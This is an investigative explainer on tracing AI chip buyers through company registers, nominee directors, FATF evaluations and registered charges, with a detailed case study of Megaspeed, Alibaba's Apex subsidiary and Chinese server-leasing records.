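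### What inspectors found

FATF, the anti-money-laundering standard-setter, grades a country's laws separately from how well they work. Its most recent evidence is the *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), based on a visit in July 2025, which rated the country "Moderate" for ownership transparency, the second-lowest of four grades. About 91% of companies and limited liability partnerships had filed details of their controllers, but ACRA, the registrar, had audited fewer than 1% of the entities on the register. During the review period, it had not inspected 45% of service providers, all in its lower-risk groups. Some 4,165 companies listed only foreign corporations as their controllers. If Alder did the same, its confidential entry would name only Birch, like the public one.

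FATF also found that police tended to get ownership information from banks and other regulated firms instead of the central register. Officials with full access may therefore trust the register less than outsiders expect. *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Finance, describes the same evaluation much more favorably. That reading has some basis, since FATF gave Singapore the higher grade of "Substantial" in seven of eleven areas, but company ownership was not one of them. FATF said it could not evaluate the central nominee registers because they had been in effect for only days when its inspectors arrived.

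The evidence on Hong Kong is old and limited. Between March 2018 and FATF's visit later that year, the Companies Registry inspected 2,580 companies, about 0.2% of the total, and found that 77% of those inspected had begun to keep a register of controllers. Inspectors could check whether the register existed, but it was too early to tell whether the names in it were correct. FATF's *Hong Kong, China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2023) rates the territory "largely compliant" on company ownership, but that rating covers only its laws. FATF's assessors are not due back until late 2029 at the earliest, according to its *Global Assessment Calendar*.

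FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the United Arab Emirates* (2020) rated the risk of criminals misusing companies there as high, particularly through complex structures and "informal nominees", and found that some registrars had only a basic grasp of beneficial ownership. The country has since rewritten its rules, and FATF has removed it from the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, as Trends MENA's *UAE removed from international money laundering grey list* reports. Delisting covers the whole anti-money-laundering system, so it is weak evidence about whether a given free zone's registrar knows who owns the companies registered there.

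In its last full evaluation of China, in 2019, FATF gave the country the lowest grade for ownership transparency. The central bank's new filings began five years later, so the grade is little help to an investigator judging their quality. FATF plans to discuss new evaluations of China and the UAE in February 2027.

### Singapore's cases against nominees and providers

A trial judge fined Zheng S$8,500, but in February 2025 the High Court replaced the fines with ten months in prison. The maximum at the time was twelve months for each offence. The court rejected the argument that he had merely been negligent, because his business depended on his not supervising the companies. Courts now presume a prison sentence for professional directors who work this way, unless the director can show why he should be spared. Basu (2026) writes in *Director's Duties Singapore 2026* that heavier penalties took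 effect in May 2026.

The ruling soon affected another provider. The Singapore Police Force's *Former Directors Of Corporate Service Provider Jailed For Companies Act Offences* (2025) reports that the two people who ran Interconnect Consultancy were each jailed for ten months. They had recruited two Singaporeans through online advertisements promising easy income, and between June and September 2020 they formed 109 companies for foreign clients with the recruits as directors. They deliberately kept the recruits from knowing what the companies did.

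Sixteen of the 109 received more than US$14.6 million from email scams. On that evidence, a searcher who assumed every company with these directors was a vehicle for fraud would have been right about one time in seven. Some of the other 93 may have escaped detection or never received money. The figure is still a useful warning against inferring fraud from shared directors, since it comes from a provider whose directors went to prison for how they ran it.

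Some people are listed as directors without their consent. In 2021 ACRA learned that a man's identity had been used to make him a director of more than 200 companies. It found that staff at a service provider had filed the appointments without his knowledge, for companies mostly owned by foreigners. ACRA cancelled the provider's registration, and the court case was still open when FATF wrote. ACRA's *An Individual Fined $108,000 for Authorising False Filings* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which a client had his provider falsely declare that another man had agreed to join the boards of twelve companies. ACRA (2025) reported that three providers' agents faced 64 charges over false declarations and missing consents from directors, and that a court sentenced them in October 2025. Someone listed on 200 boards may be a victim, so an investigator should speak to that person before publishing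 the name.

### Eleven thousand British companies

Company formation on a much larger scale came to light in London, where the High Court wound up three company-secretarial firms on 29 January 2026: Yunma Tianlong International Consulting, Busy Secretary Service and J&C Business (UK). Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that they had formed or serviced more than 11,000 companies registered in Britain, most of them linked to China. The UK Insolvency Service found that the three firms had bulk-registered companies that had no substantive operations in Britain, and had failed to carry out anti-money-laundering checks. Nearly 10,000 companies gave the same address, a unit in a metal structure beneath a viaduct in Docklands, east London.

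Winding up the three firms was a civil measure and established nothing about any individual client. The case matters to chip investigators mainly because a seller in California who receives an order from a London firm may assume the buyer is in London rather than Shenzhen. A clean register extract would confirm only that the firm exists. Searching the address takes a minute and would have shown thousands of other companies registered there, but not which were online shops and which were fronts.

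### Signs of a nominee, and what else could explain them

| Trace in public records | Why it suggests a nominee | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated directorships | Nobody could run them all | The person is a professional resident director, or somebody used the name without consent |
| No relevant career | The director of a server buyer has never worked in computing | The person is an investor who hired specialists, or the searcher has found a namesake |
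| Share transfer just before a large contract | The real owner may be stepping out of sight | A new investor is paying for the order |
| New director, secretary and address on one day | A provider may have taken over for a new client | The company changed provider |
| Shareholder with no visible means | Someone else probably supplied the capital | The capital is small, or the shareholder borrowed it |

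A director of 384 companies who worked 2,000 hours a year would have about five hours for each, including the time it takes to prepare its annual return. That is good evidence that he isn't managing a business with US$50 million of servers, but it does little to show that the business has a hidden owner, because most of his other clients may be listed openly as shareholders, as Zheng's were.

Checking a director's career depends on finding the right person, which is hard when the register hides most of an identity number. These checks are more useful when they find a link to another company than when they only find a lack of relevant experience. It is odd for a director of Alder never to have worked in computing, but if his last job was in Dune's purchasing department, the investigator has a reason to ask Dune about it.

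Alder changed hands in April 2026 and ordered its servers in June. That timing is suspicious but not conclusive, because a genuine buyer of a dormant kitchen-supply company would also want to start trading quickly. It helps to know what the new shareholder paid. If Birch bought Alder for a nominal sum and US$50 million arrived in Alder's account a few weeks later, the source of that money matters more than the share transfer. Registers rarely show the purchase price or the incoming funds, although a charge or a set of accounts sometimes will.

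In Singapore, a nominee label on the business profile shows only that the company has declared the arrangement, which honest companies also do. A director of 200 companies with no nominee label on any of them would be more unusual. The missing labels might mean that the companies have broken the filing rules.

### What settles the question

Documents and witnesses from outside the register are usually what turn suspicion into proof.

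**Bank mandates.** A mandate tells a bank who may operate an account. Er was a director of Rui Qi, whose accounts received more than US$2 million from scams. Er could not have moved the money because the foreign director was the only authorised signatory. Banks also record who the customer claims as its beneficial owner. In a drug case that FATF describes, a Hong Kong bank handed over its account-opening mandate, with the beneficial owner's details, nine days after a court order. The foreign authorities had asked for help fourteen months before. A signatory can also be a nominee, so investigators compare the mandate with where the payments went.

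**Nominee agreements.** The most direct evidence of a nominee arrangement is the contract between the nominee and the person he acts for. The Singapore High Court noted that Zheng's terms of engagement limited him to signing official forms and board resolutions and excused him from any part in running a client's company. Such a contract proves that a director was passive, but it may name only the intermediary who hired him. A share agreement like Crane's would be more useful because it would identify Dune. Investigators should check when the parties signed any such agreement, since people can backdate contracts.

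An email in which Dune's staff tell Crane how many servers to order would show control over that specific purchase, which neither a mandate nor an agreement can show. But a single message may be only a specification of the kind any customer might send a supplier, so a series of instructions about Alder's bank account, staff and shareholders is more persuasive.

Zheng's admissions supplied most of the missing facts in his case. He agreed in a statement of facts that he had never met the client and had not looked at the bank statements. A nominee can usually say who recruited and paid him, but he may know nothing more, and he has an obvious interest in seeming ignorant.

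Police and prosecutors can compel disclosure of all these records. A journalist has to wait for a leak, a lawsuit or a nominee willing to talk, and a chip seller can ask for the bank's records as a condition of the sale. The agreement and the messages would be more useful for the US headquarters test than a mandate naming Ms East, because they point to Dune.

### Should ownership registers be public?

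Britain has published the names of companies' controllers since 2016, and the European Union adopted a similar rule for its members in 2018. Supporters of public registers argue that closed ones help only the officials with access, who seldom search them without a reason. With a public register, a chip seller in California can check a buyer in London without asking permission. A journalist can compare thousands of entries and notice that one person supposedly controls 300 companies. Outsiders also find mistakes. Findley and colleagues cite entries in the British register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX.

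Opponents of public ownership registers argue that they can endanger people who have done nothing wrong. An entry shows strangers, including extortionists and kidnappers, what someone owns, and nobody can recall the information once others have copied it. The EU's Court of Justice accepted much of this argument in November 2022, in two cases from Luxembourg. It struck down the rule giving the general public access, finding that it seriously interfered with privacy and data protection and went beyond what was strictly necessary. The court recognised that journalists and campaign groups working on financial crime have a legitimate interest in the data, and a 2024 EU directive gives them a route to it. But they have to apply, and a company that is merely curious about a customer may not qualify.

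Much of the disagreement is about who would catch a lie. Defenders of closed registers expect officials and banks to do it, while defenders of open ones expect the public to. FATF's figures from Singapore are discouraging for the first view, since under 1% of entities were audited. The British register was public throughout the years in which three firms added thousands of companies to it, so openness did not deter them, though it did allow anyone to count the companies under the viaduct.

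Evidence on whether making ownership public changes behaviour is weak. Public registers were the main new ownership policy between the two rounds of *Global Shell Games*, and providers did not become more careful. But the study scored providers on whether they asked for identification, so the score would not have changed if honest clients had started declaring their ownership publicly. The registers of that period also accepted names without proof. Findley and colleagues leave open whether the lack of improvement is due to the experiment or to the unverified registers.

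A public register is probably less useful to a chip investigator than its supporters hope, but it still has some value. Crane could falsely list himself as Alder's beneficial owner, and the entry would look the same as a true one. But it would be a specific, dated statement, and he could be prosecuted for making it falsely. An investigator could question Crane and Dune about it and compare it with what each had told the bank.

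## Megaspeed traced through the records of several countries

Reporters have searched the company registers of at least six countries for Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that called the company Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and Singapore's police are looking into possible breaches of local law. Neither had announced charges against Megaspeed by early December 2026, and the company denies wrongdoing. The case returned to the news in November 2026 because of reports about the Nvidia chief executive's personal ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, but most of the filings predate those reports.

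### Three owners in eight months

Megaspeed registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese games company listed in Hong Kong. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, gives the company's later history from the records of ACRA, Singapore's company registrar. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds the dates Megaspeed's officers took up their posts.

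| Date | Event | Source of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 7Road International forms | Singapore register |
| March 2023 | It becomes Megaspeed International, its shares pass to Huang Le Limited, and Alice Huang becomes managing director | Singapore register |
| October 2023 | Swiftdata forms, and a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, becomes its director on the 31st | Singapore register |
| November 2023 | Swiftdata acquires all 10 million Megaspeed shares, and Tan replaces Huang as director | Singapore register |
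| 14 November 2023 | Megaspeed becomes an Nvidia Cloud Partner | Caixin |
| 18 June 2024 | Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledges assets to an Alibaba company | Malaysian register |

Megaspeed's company was more than seven years old when it changed its name. News reports often give 2023 as the founding year, which fits the business but not the company. Like Alder, the invented kitchen supplier, the company would not be flagged by BIS's check for buyers founded after October 2022.

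The Singapore register lists Huang Le Limited as the shareholder from March 2023. Bloomberg identified it as a British Virgin Islands company that Alice Huang controlled. Huang Le is her Chinese name, so the connection is easy to guess, but the Singapore entry alone does not establish it.

The next owner, Swiftdata, had registered capital of only S$50,000 (about $39,000) and a sole shareholder, Tan, according to a Caixin investigation published on 4 December 2026 and reproduced in China Digital Times' *【404文库】财新｜康伟与黄乐的算力帝国崩塌 鸠占鹊巢后前景几何* (2026). Yet Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, about seven weeks after Swiftdata acquired it. Tan may have had other money, Megaspeed may have owed so much that its shares were cheap, or someone else may have paid. The purchase price would help to distinguish these explanations, but registers rarely show it.

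Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed became an official Nvidia partner four days after the change of owner. Caixin dates the partnership to 14 November, so the share transfer took place on about 10 November. That fits Reuters' finding that Tan joined Megaspeed's board less than two weeks after 31 October. Nvidia can hardly have vetted a new owner from scratch in four days, so it presumably made most of its decision while Huang was in charge.

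The US headquarters test for chip buyers also took effect that month, which may have motivated the transfer. But Huang Le Limited was already an offshore company, so selling to a Singaporean would have helped with the test only if Huang ran that company from China.

AsiaOne and Reuters spell Tan's name "Tan Yong Peng", while Liang spells it "Tan Yong Pong", including in the signature on a company statement of 12 November 2026. *The Megaspeed Mystery* (Cheong and Lim, 2025), which traced his other companies through Singapore's records, also uses "Pong", so that spelling is probably correct. Tan started his first two businesses in 1996. Most of his companies have since closed, leaving him with three live ones, including Megaspeed. A search for nominees with hundreds of directorships would therefore not have found him.

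### Cash of $5.7 million and imports of $4.6 billion

Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 chips, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Bloomberg analysed. That is roughly 800 times the cash Megaspeed held at the end of 2023. (Thairath mistakenly gives the ratio as "many thousands".) The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets one day's bank balance against two years of purchases, and growing companies often buy equipment with borrowed money or customers' deposits. But it shows that somebody else must have supplied nearly all the funds.

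Megaspeed's accounts contain part of the answer.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $33 million | $3 billion |
| Revenue | Zero | $294 million |
| Loss after tax | $21,283 | $20 million |

Megaspeed could not use Singapore's exemption from publishing financial statements because its shares were held by another company, Swiftdata. Having Swiftdata between Tan and Megaspeed therefore put more information on the public record.

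Megaspeed spent only $844,555 on investing activities in 2024, which looks odd beside a $3 billion rise in assets because a company would normally record server purchases under that heading. Its subsidiaries likely bought the servers. If the figures cover only the parent company, much of the $3 billion may be money that those subsidiaries owed it. Caixin reports that Megaspeed's main customer, an Alibaba subsidiary called Apex, prepaid more than $2 billion in 2024. If so, the prepayment would explain most of the growth in assets, and the accounts would have to show it as a liability to Apex because Megaspeed had not yet earned the money.

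The accounts can also be used to check what Megaspeed told others. Caixin obtained an early business plan that forecast revenue of $320 million for 2024, close to the actual figure. The plan also described an allocation of nearly 3,000 servers from Nvidia in the last quarter of 2023. At the prices Megaspeed's subsidiary later paid, those servers would have cost about $730 million, over twenty times Megaspeed's total assets at the end of 2023, so Megaspeed cannot have received and paid for them by then.

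### The registered offices and a director in five countries

In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registered address from an office building in Jurong East to a unit in Midview City, another Singapore business complex. When reporters from The Straits Times visited the unit in November, they found an interior design firm. Its co-founder said the firm had been the unit's only occupier for four years and that he knew nothing of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. The newspaper had visited the Jurong East address in October 2025 and found a professional services firm.

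Company records suggest that a shared company secretary may explain why the design firm's address is in Swiftdata's file. According to AsiaOne's *Owner of Megaspeed* (2026), one person is company secretary of Swiftdata, Megaspeed, the design firm and a holding company that uses the same unit. Whoever filed the change may have used the address of one of the secretary's other clients. The reports do not accuse the secretary of wrongdoing, and it is unclear who chose the address.

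Network analysis software would link the design firm to Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, through a shared address and a shared secretary, and might rank the firm among the group's closest associates. But the two links probably have the same cause, so they should count as one, and a visit produced an innocent explanation. The wrong address is still evidence about Swiftdata, because the owner of a company with $3 billion in assets could not be found at its official address.

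Megaspeed's registered office is in Ocean Financial Centre, a tower in Singapore's business district. The office showed no sign of activity in October 2025, and reporters could not get in a year later. A cloud company can keep its servers and engineers elsewhere, so an empty head office does not prove that Megaspeed has no business.

Reuters then searched records abroad, and EconoTimes' *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang's Home Address* (2026) summarises the findings. A 29-year-old man named Kai Kang was the only officer of the Megaspeed affiliates in the United States and Australia, both formed in 2024, and a director of those in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The American record was in Delaware, and the Australian one also named Megaspeed's Singapore-based parent as a shareholder. Five companies in one group are very unlikely to have different directors with the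 same name, so this is a strong match.

AsiaOne and EconoTimes disagree about the addresses. AsiaOne mentions a small store in Sydney, while EconoTimes reports two places. One is the Australian company's address in Sydney, which a concierge described as a virtual office, and the other is a shop in Victoria, which the filings give as Kang's own address. EconoTimes is more specific and quotes someone at each place, so AsiaOne probably merged the two.

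Someone close to Kang told Reuters that he lived in Shanghai and had no role in the business. AsiaOne reported more narrowly that he was not involved with Megaspeed in Singapore. Reuters could not reach him. He may be a genuine manager, a nominee, or a person whose name others used without his full understanding, and the registers cannot show which. Nobody has publicly accused him of an offence.

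### What Speedmatrix pledged to Apex

The most useful filing is a registered charge granted by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Under an agreement dated 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix gave Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) security over certain computer and networking equipment, intellectual property and associated rights. Apex would have a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. Cheong and Liang obtained the records for *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) and found that the charge was still active in Malaysia on 11 November 2026.

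Apex belongs to Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping and cloud computing company. It was registered in Singapore in July 2023, and its registered address is in a building that Alibaba leases with Lazada, its shopping subsidiary.

Bloomberg gave a different account of the collateral, based on Singapore records. Stanciuc (2026) relates in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* that Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance on the same day, and that Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix as security. Both accounts may be right, since Speedmatrix could pledge its own equipment and Megaspeed, as its parent, could pledge the shares. One deal could therefore have produced a charge in each country. Creditors often want both, because taking over a whole company can be easier than seizing its machines one by one. If Apex had taken the shares, Speedmatrix's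 ultimate parent would have been headquartered in China.

The charge is good evidence that by mid-2024 Speedmatrix had obligations to an Alibaba company and had put up assets to secure them, because a creditor that wants to recover its money has little reason to register a fictitious claim. But a charge can secure a changing balance, so it doesn't establish how much Apex paid. An active entry also doesn't show what Speedmatrix still owed in November 2026, since it may be active only because nobody had filed a release.

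The charge is much weaker evidence about the chips. A company can later move equipment it has pledged, and a list of pledged equipment does not show who is using it. Holding security over the servers also did not make Apex their owner.

The timing does connect the payment to the chips. Customs records cited by Bloomberg show that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit under a January 2024 agreement for Megaspeed to rent computing power to Alibaba. The person said new cloud companies usually wait for a guaranteed customer before buying chips. This explanation is commercially reasonable, and it also confirms that Alibaba paid before the chips arrived.

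Culper Research, an American short seller, drew attention to the link in May 2026. It alleged that Alibaba may have been the source of billions of dollars that Megaspeed spent on Nvidia chips, with Apex as the go-between. Culper stood to profit if its report drove down Nvidia's share price, so there is reason to be wary of its guesses and of what it chose to leave out. This does not weaken the evidence of the charge, because Cheong and Liang obtained the corporate records themselves.

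### Matching Apex's orders to Speedmatrix's purchases

Leaked or confidential business records can fill some of the gaps that a charge leaves. Reuters reviewed 110 internal entries from 2024 and 2025 for *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which ran in The Straits Times. The entries total about $13.3 billion, but they include deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so the total is not a sales figure. Caixin, which obtained hundreds of documents, lists eight batches of computing power that Apex had ordered by mid-2025.

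Reuters counts machines, while Caixin gives the computing power of each batch in petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). The two lists can be compared by division. The seventh batch was 17,786.176 petaflops, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips:

17,786.176 ÷ 2,248 = 7.912 petaflops per server

A standard server holds eight such chips, so each would supply 0.989 petaflops, the usual rating of an H200 for 16-bit arithmetic. The same calculation works for five other batches.

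| Apex's order, from Caixin | Petaflops | Matching entry, from Reuters | Petaflops per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third batch | 8,608.256 | 1,088 H100 servers | 7.912 |
| Fourth batch | 18,688.144 | 2,362 H100 servers | 7.912 |
| Sixth batch | 6,456.192 | 816 H200 servers | 7.912 |
| Seventh batch | 17,786.176 | 2,248 H200 servers | 7.912 |
| Eighth batch | 79,200 | 440 Blackwell systems | 180 |
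| Ninth batch | 110,700 | 615 Blackwell modules | 180 |

The first four matching entries are purchases by Speedmatrix. The last two are deposits from Apex for machines with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A later agreement with Apex added 44,820 petaflops, which is exactly 249 times 180. Speedmatrix ordered 249 Blackwell modules in July 2025.

This many exact matches cannot plausibly be a coincidence. If the records are authentic, Speedmatrix was buying machines in the quantities that Apex had ordered. But Reuters and Caixin may have seen some of the same documents, so their agreement is not independent proof of authenticity. Reuters also could not establish which transactions went through, who ended up using all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained any US licences the deals required.

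The deposits were large for a rental agreement. Apex's two Blackwell deposits, $1.52 billion and $2.12 billion, each come to about $3.45 million per machine. Speedmatrix's July order came to $804 million, or $3.23 million per module, plus $136 million for components. The models may differ, but Apex seems to have agreed to advance close to the full price of the hardware.

A central question for investigators is whether Apex was renting Megaspeed's servers or Megaspeed was buying servers for Apex. Before November 2026, US rules generally allowed such a rental but required a licence for such a purchase.

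Several facts support the rental explanation. The records describe computing services, the deposits were refundable, and the main agreement ran until March 2028. Megaspeed also arranged space for the machines, including 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia under a seven-year deal valued at $897 million. A company that only wanted to send servers on to China would not have needed that much space.

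Caixin describes a business model, set out in Megaspeed's own documents, in which a Chinese cloud company would first settle the specifications, price and quantity of the chips with Nvidia. The cloud company would then sign a lease with a guaranteed minimum payment, and Megaspeed would place the order. A customer that chooses the machines, negotiates their price, advances most of the money and takes security over them looks a lot like a buyer. But a large customer might ask for the same terms in a genuine lease, since it would be taking most of the financial risk. Neither a court nor BIS has published a ruling on whether the arrangement is a lease or a sale.

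### Who ran the company

On paper, Tan controls Megaspeed, as the owner of Swiftdata and the only director of both companies. This agrees with Nvidia's December 2025 statement, reported by Thairath, that Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia added that its own inquiries had found no evidence of diversion and that it had accounted for all the chips during several data-centre inspections.

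The part about shareholders matches the Singapore register from November 2023. It would not have been true of the previous owner if, as Bloomberg and Caixin report, Alice Huang controlled Huang Le Limited. It does not show whether Tan was the beneficial owner or a nominee.

There is good evidence that the register was incomplete about who ran Megaspeed. It records that Huang left as managing director in November 2023. In a joint statement in November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce agents had interviewed her in June 2025, and described her as the company's chief executive at that time. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. Liang asked the company what role she had held until then and received no reply. An executive need not sit on the board, so the entry recording her departure as a director may be accurate. Still, an investigator who relied on the register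 would have treated her as a former officer for 21 months while she still worked there.

Caixin's sources inside and close to the company said Tan only signed papers, while Kang Wei, the founder of a Shanghai investment firm where Huang had worked, made the real decisions. Huang handled personnel, administration and dealings with Nvidia. According to one source, everyone at Megaspeed knew Kang was in charge, but he signed nothing and no company in the group listed him as a director or legal representative. The source thought the only possible trace of him in public filings was an Australian director of the Indonesian subsidiary who shared his surname. That description fits Kai Kang, but the source was repeating hearsay, and a shared surname is poor evidence of a connection.

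The sources also said that most of the operations staff worked in mainland China and had employment contracts with companies linked to Kang. If so, Nvidia could have been wrong about where people ran the business even if it was right about the shareholders. The location might matter more in law, because the US headquarters test covers any buyer headquartered in China, whoever owns its shares. Evidence that managers directed Megaspeed from Shanghai could therefore bring it within the test even if it had no Chinese parent.

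According to Caixin, Kang and Huang had tried to control the business through nominee holdings and then lost it in a struggle over the company seals. A Chinese company uses its official seal to authorise contracts and bank documents, so whoever has the seal can often act for the company. Hidden owners always risk losing control, because the nominee has the legal title and the owners may not want to explain the arrangement to a court.

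These claims are detailed, and Caixin had documents and several informants. But most of the informants are anonymous, and each side in a fight for control has reasons to blame the other. Kang is in custody over what Caixin calls another case. Singapore decided in February 2026 not to prosecute Huang. Its home affairs ministry said in November that there was not enough evidence to link her to any false declarations by Megaspeed.

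### The US inquiry and the Entity List

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring of chip sales found suspicious activity. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), citing the joint statement, reports that the department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list and Commerce agents inspected a site with Singapore's police. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal side, as Caixin's *美国司法部及商务部：2024年就调查过黄乐的Megaspeed 将继续调查* (2026) also reports.

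Six months after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, Nvidia was still telling Bloomberg that it had found no diversion. The "no sell" decision complicates Nvidia's reassurances but doesn't contradict them, since a cautious seller may refuse a customer during an investigation without having found anything wrong. In the month after the ban, Speedmatrix placed its $804 million order with Aivres, a Californian server company with ownership links to the Chinese manufacturer Inspur. It is unclear whether Aivres delivered the machines.

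On 23 November 2026, BIS announced that it was adding seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex, a Malaysian company called MSFusion and two other Megaspeed subsidiaries. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. It did not state in the rule that diversion had occurred or identify any chips that had reached an unauthorised user. Bloomberg could not learn what led BIS to include Apex.

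The listing still has serious consequences, because BIS will presumptively refuse licences to supply any of the seven companies. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes this as barring Megaspeed from American chips, which is close to the practical effect but overstates the rule.

The rule lists PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, although "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company and Caixin describes PT Megaspeed as the Indonesian subsidiary. BIS may have had a Malaysian address for it. A compliance officer who searched only for Indonesian companies could miss the entry. The rule also gives "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singapore and Thai companies, so a search for the old name should find them.

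Alibaba called the addition of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use every legal avenue. Megaspeed says it obeys the laws of every relevant country, including US export controls. On 12 November it announced that an American law firm would count its AI processors and check its compliance. Nvidia's chief executive told a House hearing on 1 December that Nvidia had followed US export law and had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them to China.

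The law firm's count could be more informative than any of the company filings if Megaspeed publishes it with serial numbers. Bloomberg found that the number of imported chips did not match the data-centre capacity it could identify, but it found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

| Claim | Record | Strength | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan owns Megaspeed through Swiftdata | Singapore register | Strong for registered ownership | Whether he holds the shares for someone else |
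| Huang remained an executive after leaving the board | US joint statement and Megaspeed's own departure date | Strong | What powers she had |
| Kang Wei controlled Megaspeed | Caixin's documents and informants | Moderate | A nominee agreement, bank mandate or signed instructions |
| Alibaba's subsidiary advanced money before the chip imports | Malaysian charge, Singapore records and customs data | Strong | Bank statements showing the total |
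| Speedmatrix bought machines to fill Apex's orders | Matching quantities in internal records | Strong if the records are authentic | Delivery papers |
| Chips went to China | No company filing; a gap between imports and known data-centre capacity | Weak | Serial numbers and a full inspection |

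## Tracing buyers inside China through financing and ownership records

Company filings don't show any of Megaspeed's chips in China. Investigators can also start with a company in China that has servers and look for the lender that financed them. Lenders publish descriptions of the equipment they finance. In November 2026, reporters used those descriptions to find hundreds of AI servers and modules at companies linked to the family and associates of Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive.

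### Why lenders publish lists of servers

China's central bank runs an online registry of equipment and other movable property that companies have pledged or leased. Since 2021, lenders have also registered new equipment mortgages there instead of with the market regulator, so an investigator who checks only the company register can miss them. The lender or leasing company files the entry, which names both parties and describes the property. As with the company registers, the registry does not check that the description is true.

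Suppose Hazel, the invented server buyer in China, wants 128 servers but cannot pay for them at once. Juniper, a leasing company, buys them and leases them to Hazel for three years in return for monthly payments. Juniper is the legal owner, but the servers are in Hazel's data centre, and Hazel could pledge them to a bank that doesn't know about the lease. Under China's Civil Code, Juniper cannot enforce its ownership against a bank that acted in good faith unless Juniper has registered the lease. If several lenders have registered claims on the same equipment, the earliest registered claim usually has priority. Juniper therefore registers the lease quickly and wants other lenders to find the entry.

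Juniper, the lender, also has a reason to be specific. The rules accept a general description if it identifies the property, but servers look much alike, so an entry for "computer equipment" would invite a dispute over which machines it covered. A careful lender gives the number of servers, the model, perhaps the serial numbers, and the building where it would go to repossess them. Some lenders attach a full inventory with values. Juniper fills in the form, though Hazel might prefer to keep these details private.

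The recorded location of financed equipment deserves more trust than its stated value. A lender that gets the location wrong may struggle to recover its property, but it loses less by accepting a generous valuation. Chinese courts have dealt with leases over equipment that was worth far less than the contract stated or did not exist.

Refinancing can also lead a searcher to count the same servers twice. Suppose Hazel pays off Juniper after six months with money from a second leasing company, Larch, which takes over ownership and leases the same 128 servers back to Hazel. Larch files its own entry, and until Juniper cancels the old one, a searcher will count 256 servers at Hazel and double their real value.

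Searches use the borrower's Chinese name, and former names are also worth trying. A missing entry does little to rule out a server purchase, because a company that paid cash has no lender to file one.

### The Shanghai and Wuhu servers

Reuters examined dozens of entries from this registry and found up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million, plus $31 million of networking equipment (*Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China*, The Korea Times, 2026).

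| Record | Equipment | Amount | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leases by Century Litong, May to December 2024 | Up to 512 servers | RMB 1.42 billion (about $200 million), as declared | A Shanghai data centre, in four of the five |
| Pledge by Wuhu Century Longteng, April 2026 | 252 AI computing modules | Loan of $70 million | Not given |
| Separate inventory | More than 10,000 ConnectX-7 network cards and 730 BlueField-3 units, both made by Nvidia | Not given for this list alone | The same Shanghai data centre |

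Century Litong rents out servers and is one of Nvidia's preferred cloud partners. The Shanghai site is the Yangtze River Delta AI supercomputing centre, a $6.3 billion complex that the games company Century Huatong developed. Wuhu Century Longteng is part of a second data-centre project about 300 kilometres inland and pledged its modules to Ping An Bank.

The first two rows add up to Reuters' totals, 764 machines and $270 million. But the $70 million is the size of a loan secured on the modules. Unless their declared value happened to be the same, the $270 million adds the value of one set of machines to the debt on another. The word "module" is also ambiguous. These modules work out at about $278,000 each, while the Blackwell modules that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered cost more than $3 million each, so they are presumably different products.

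The number of servers could be lower than 764. China Money Network, which summarises the Reuters findings, notes that the values describe property under financing arrangements and need not represent separate purchases. Two of the deals each covered 128 servers, one at up to $450,000 per server and the other at $57 million in total, or about $445,000 per server. These may be two similar batches or one batch that changed financier, and serial numbers would show which.

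The declared values in the five leases average about $390,000 per server, while Megaspeed's subsidiary paid roughly $245,000 for servers with eight top-end chips. A buyer relying on smugglers would expect to pay more, but Chinese sales tax, networking, installation and an optimistic valuation could also account for much of the gap. The higher price is therefore at most a reason to investigate further.

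#### What the entries suggest about the chips

Reuters said the records do not establish that the servers contained chips barred from export to China, or how and when the equipment entered the country. One entry comes close to identifying the chips. It describes 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, 1,024 in all, and gives their computing power as "989 PFLOPs".

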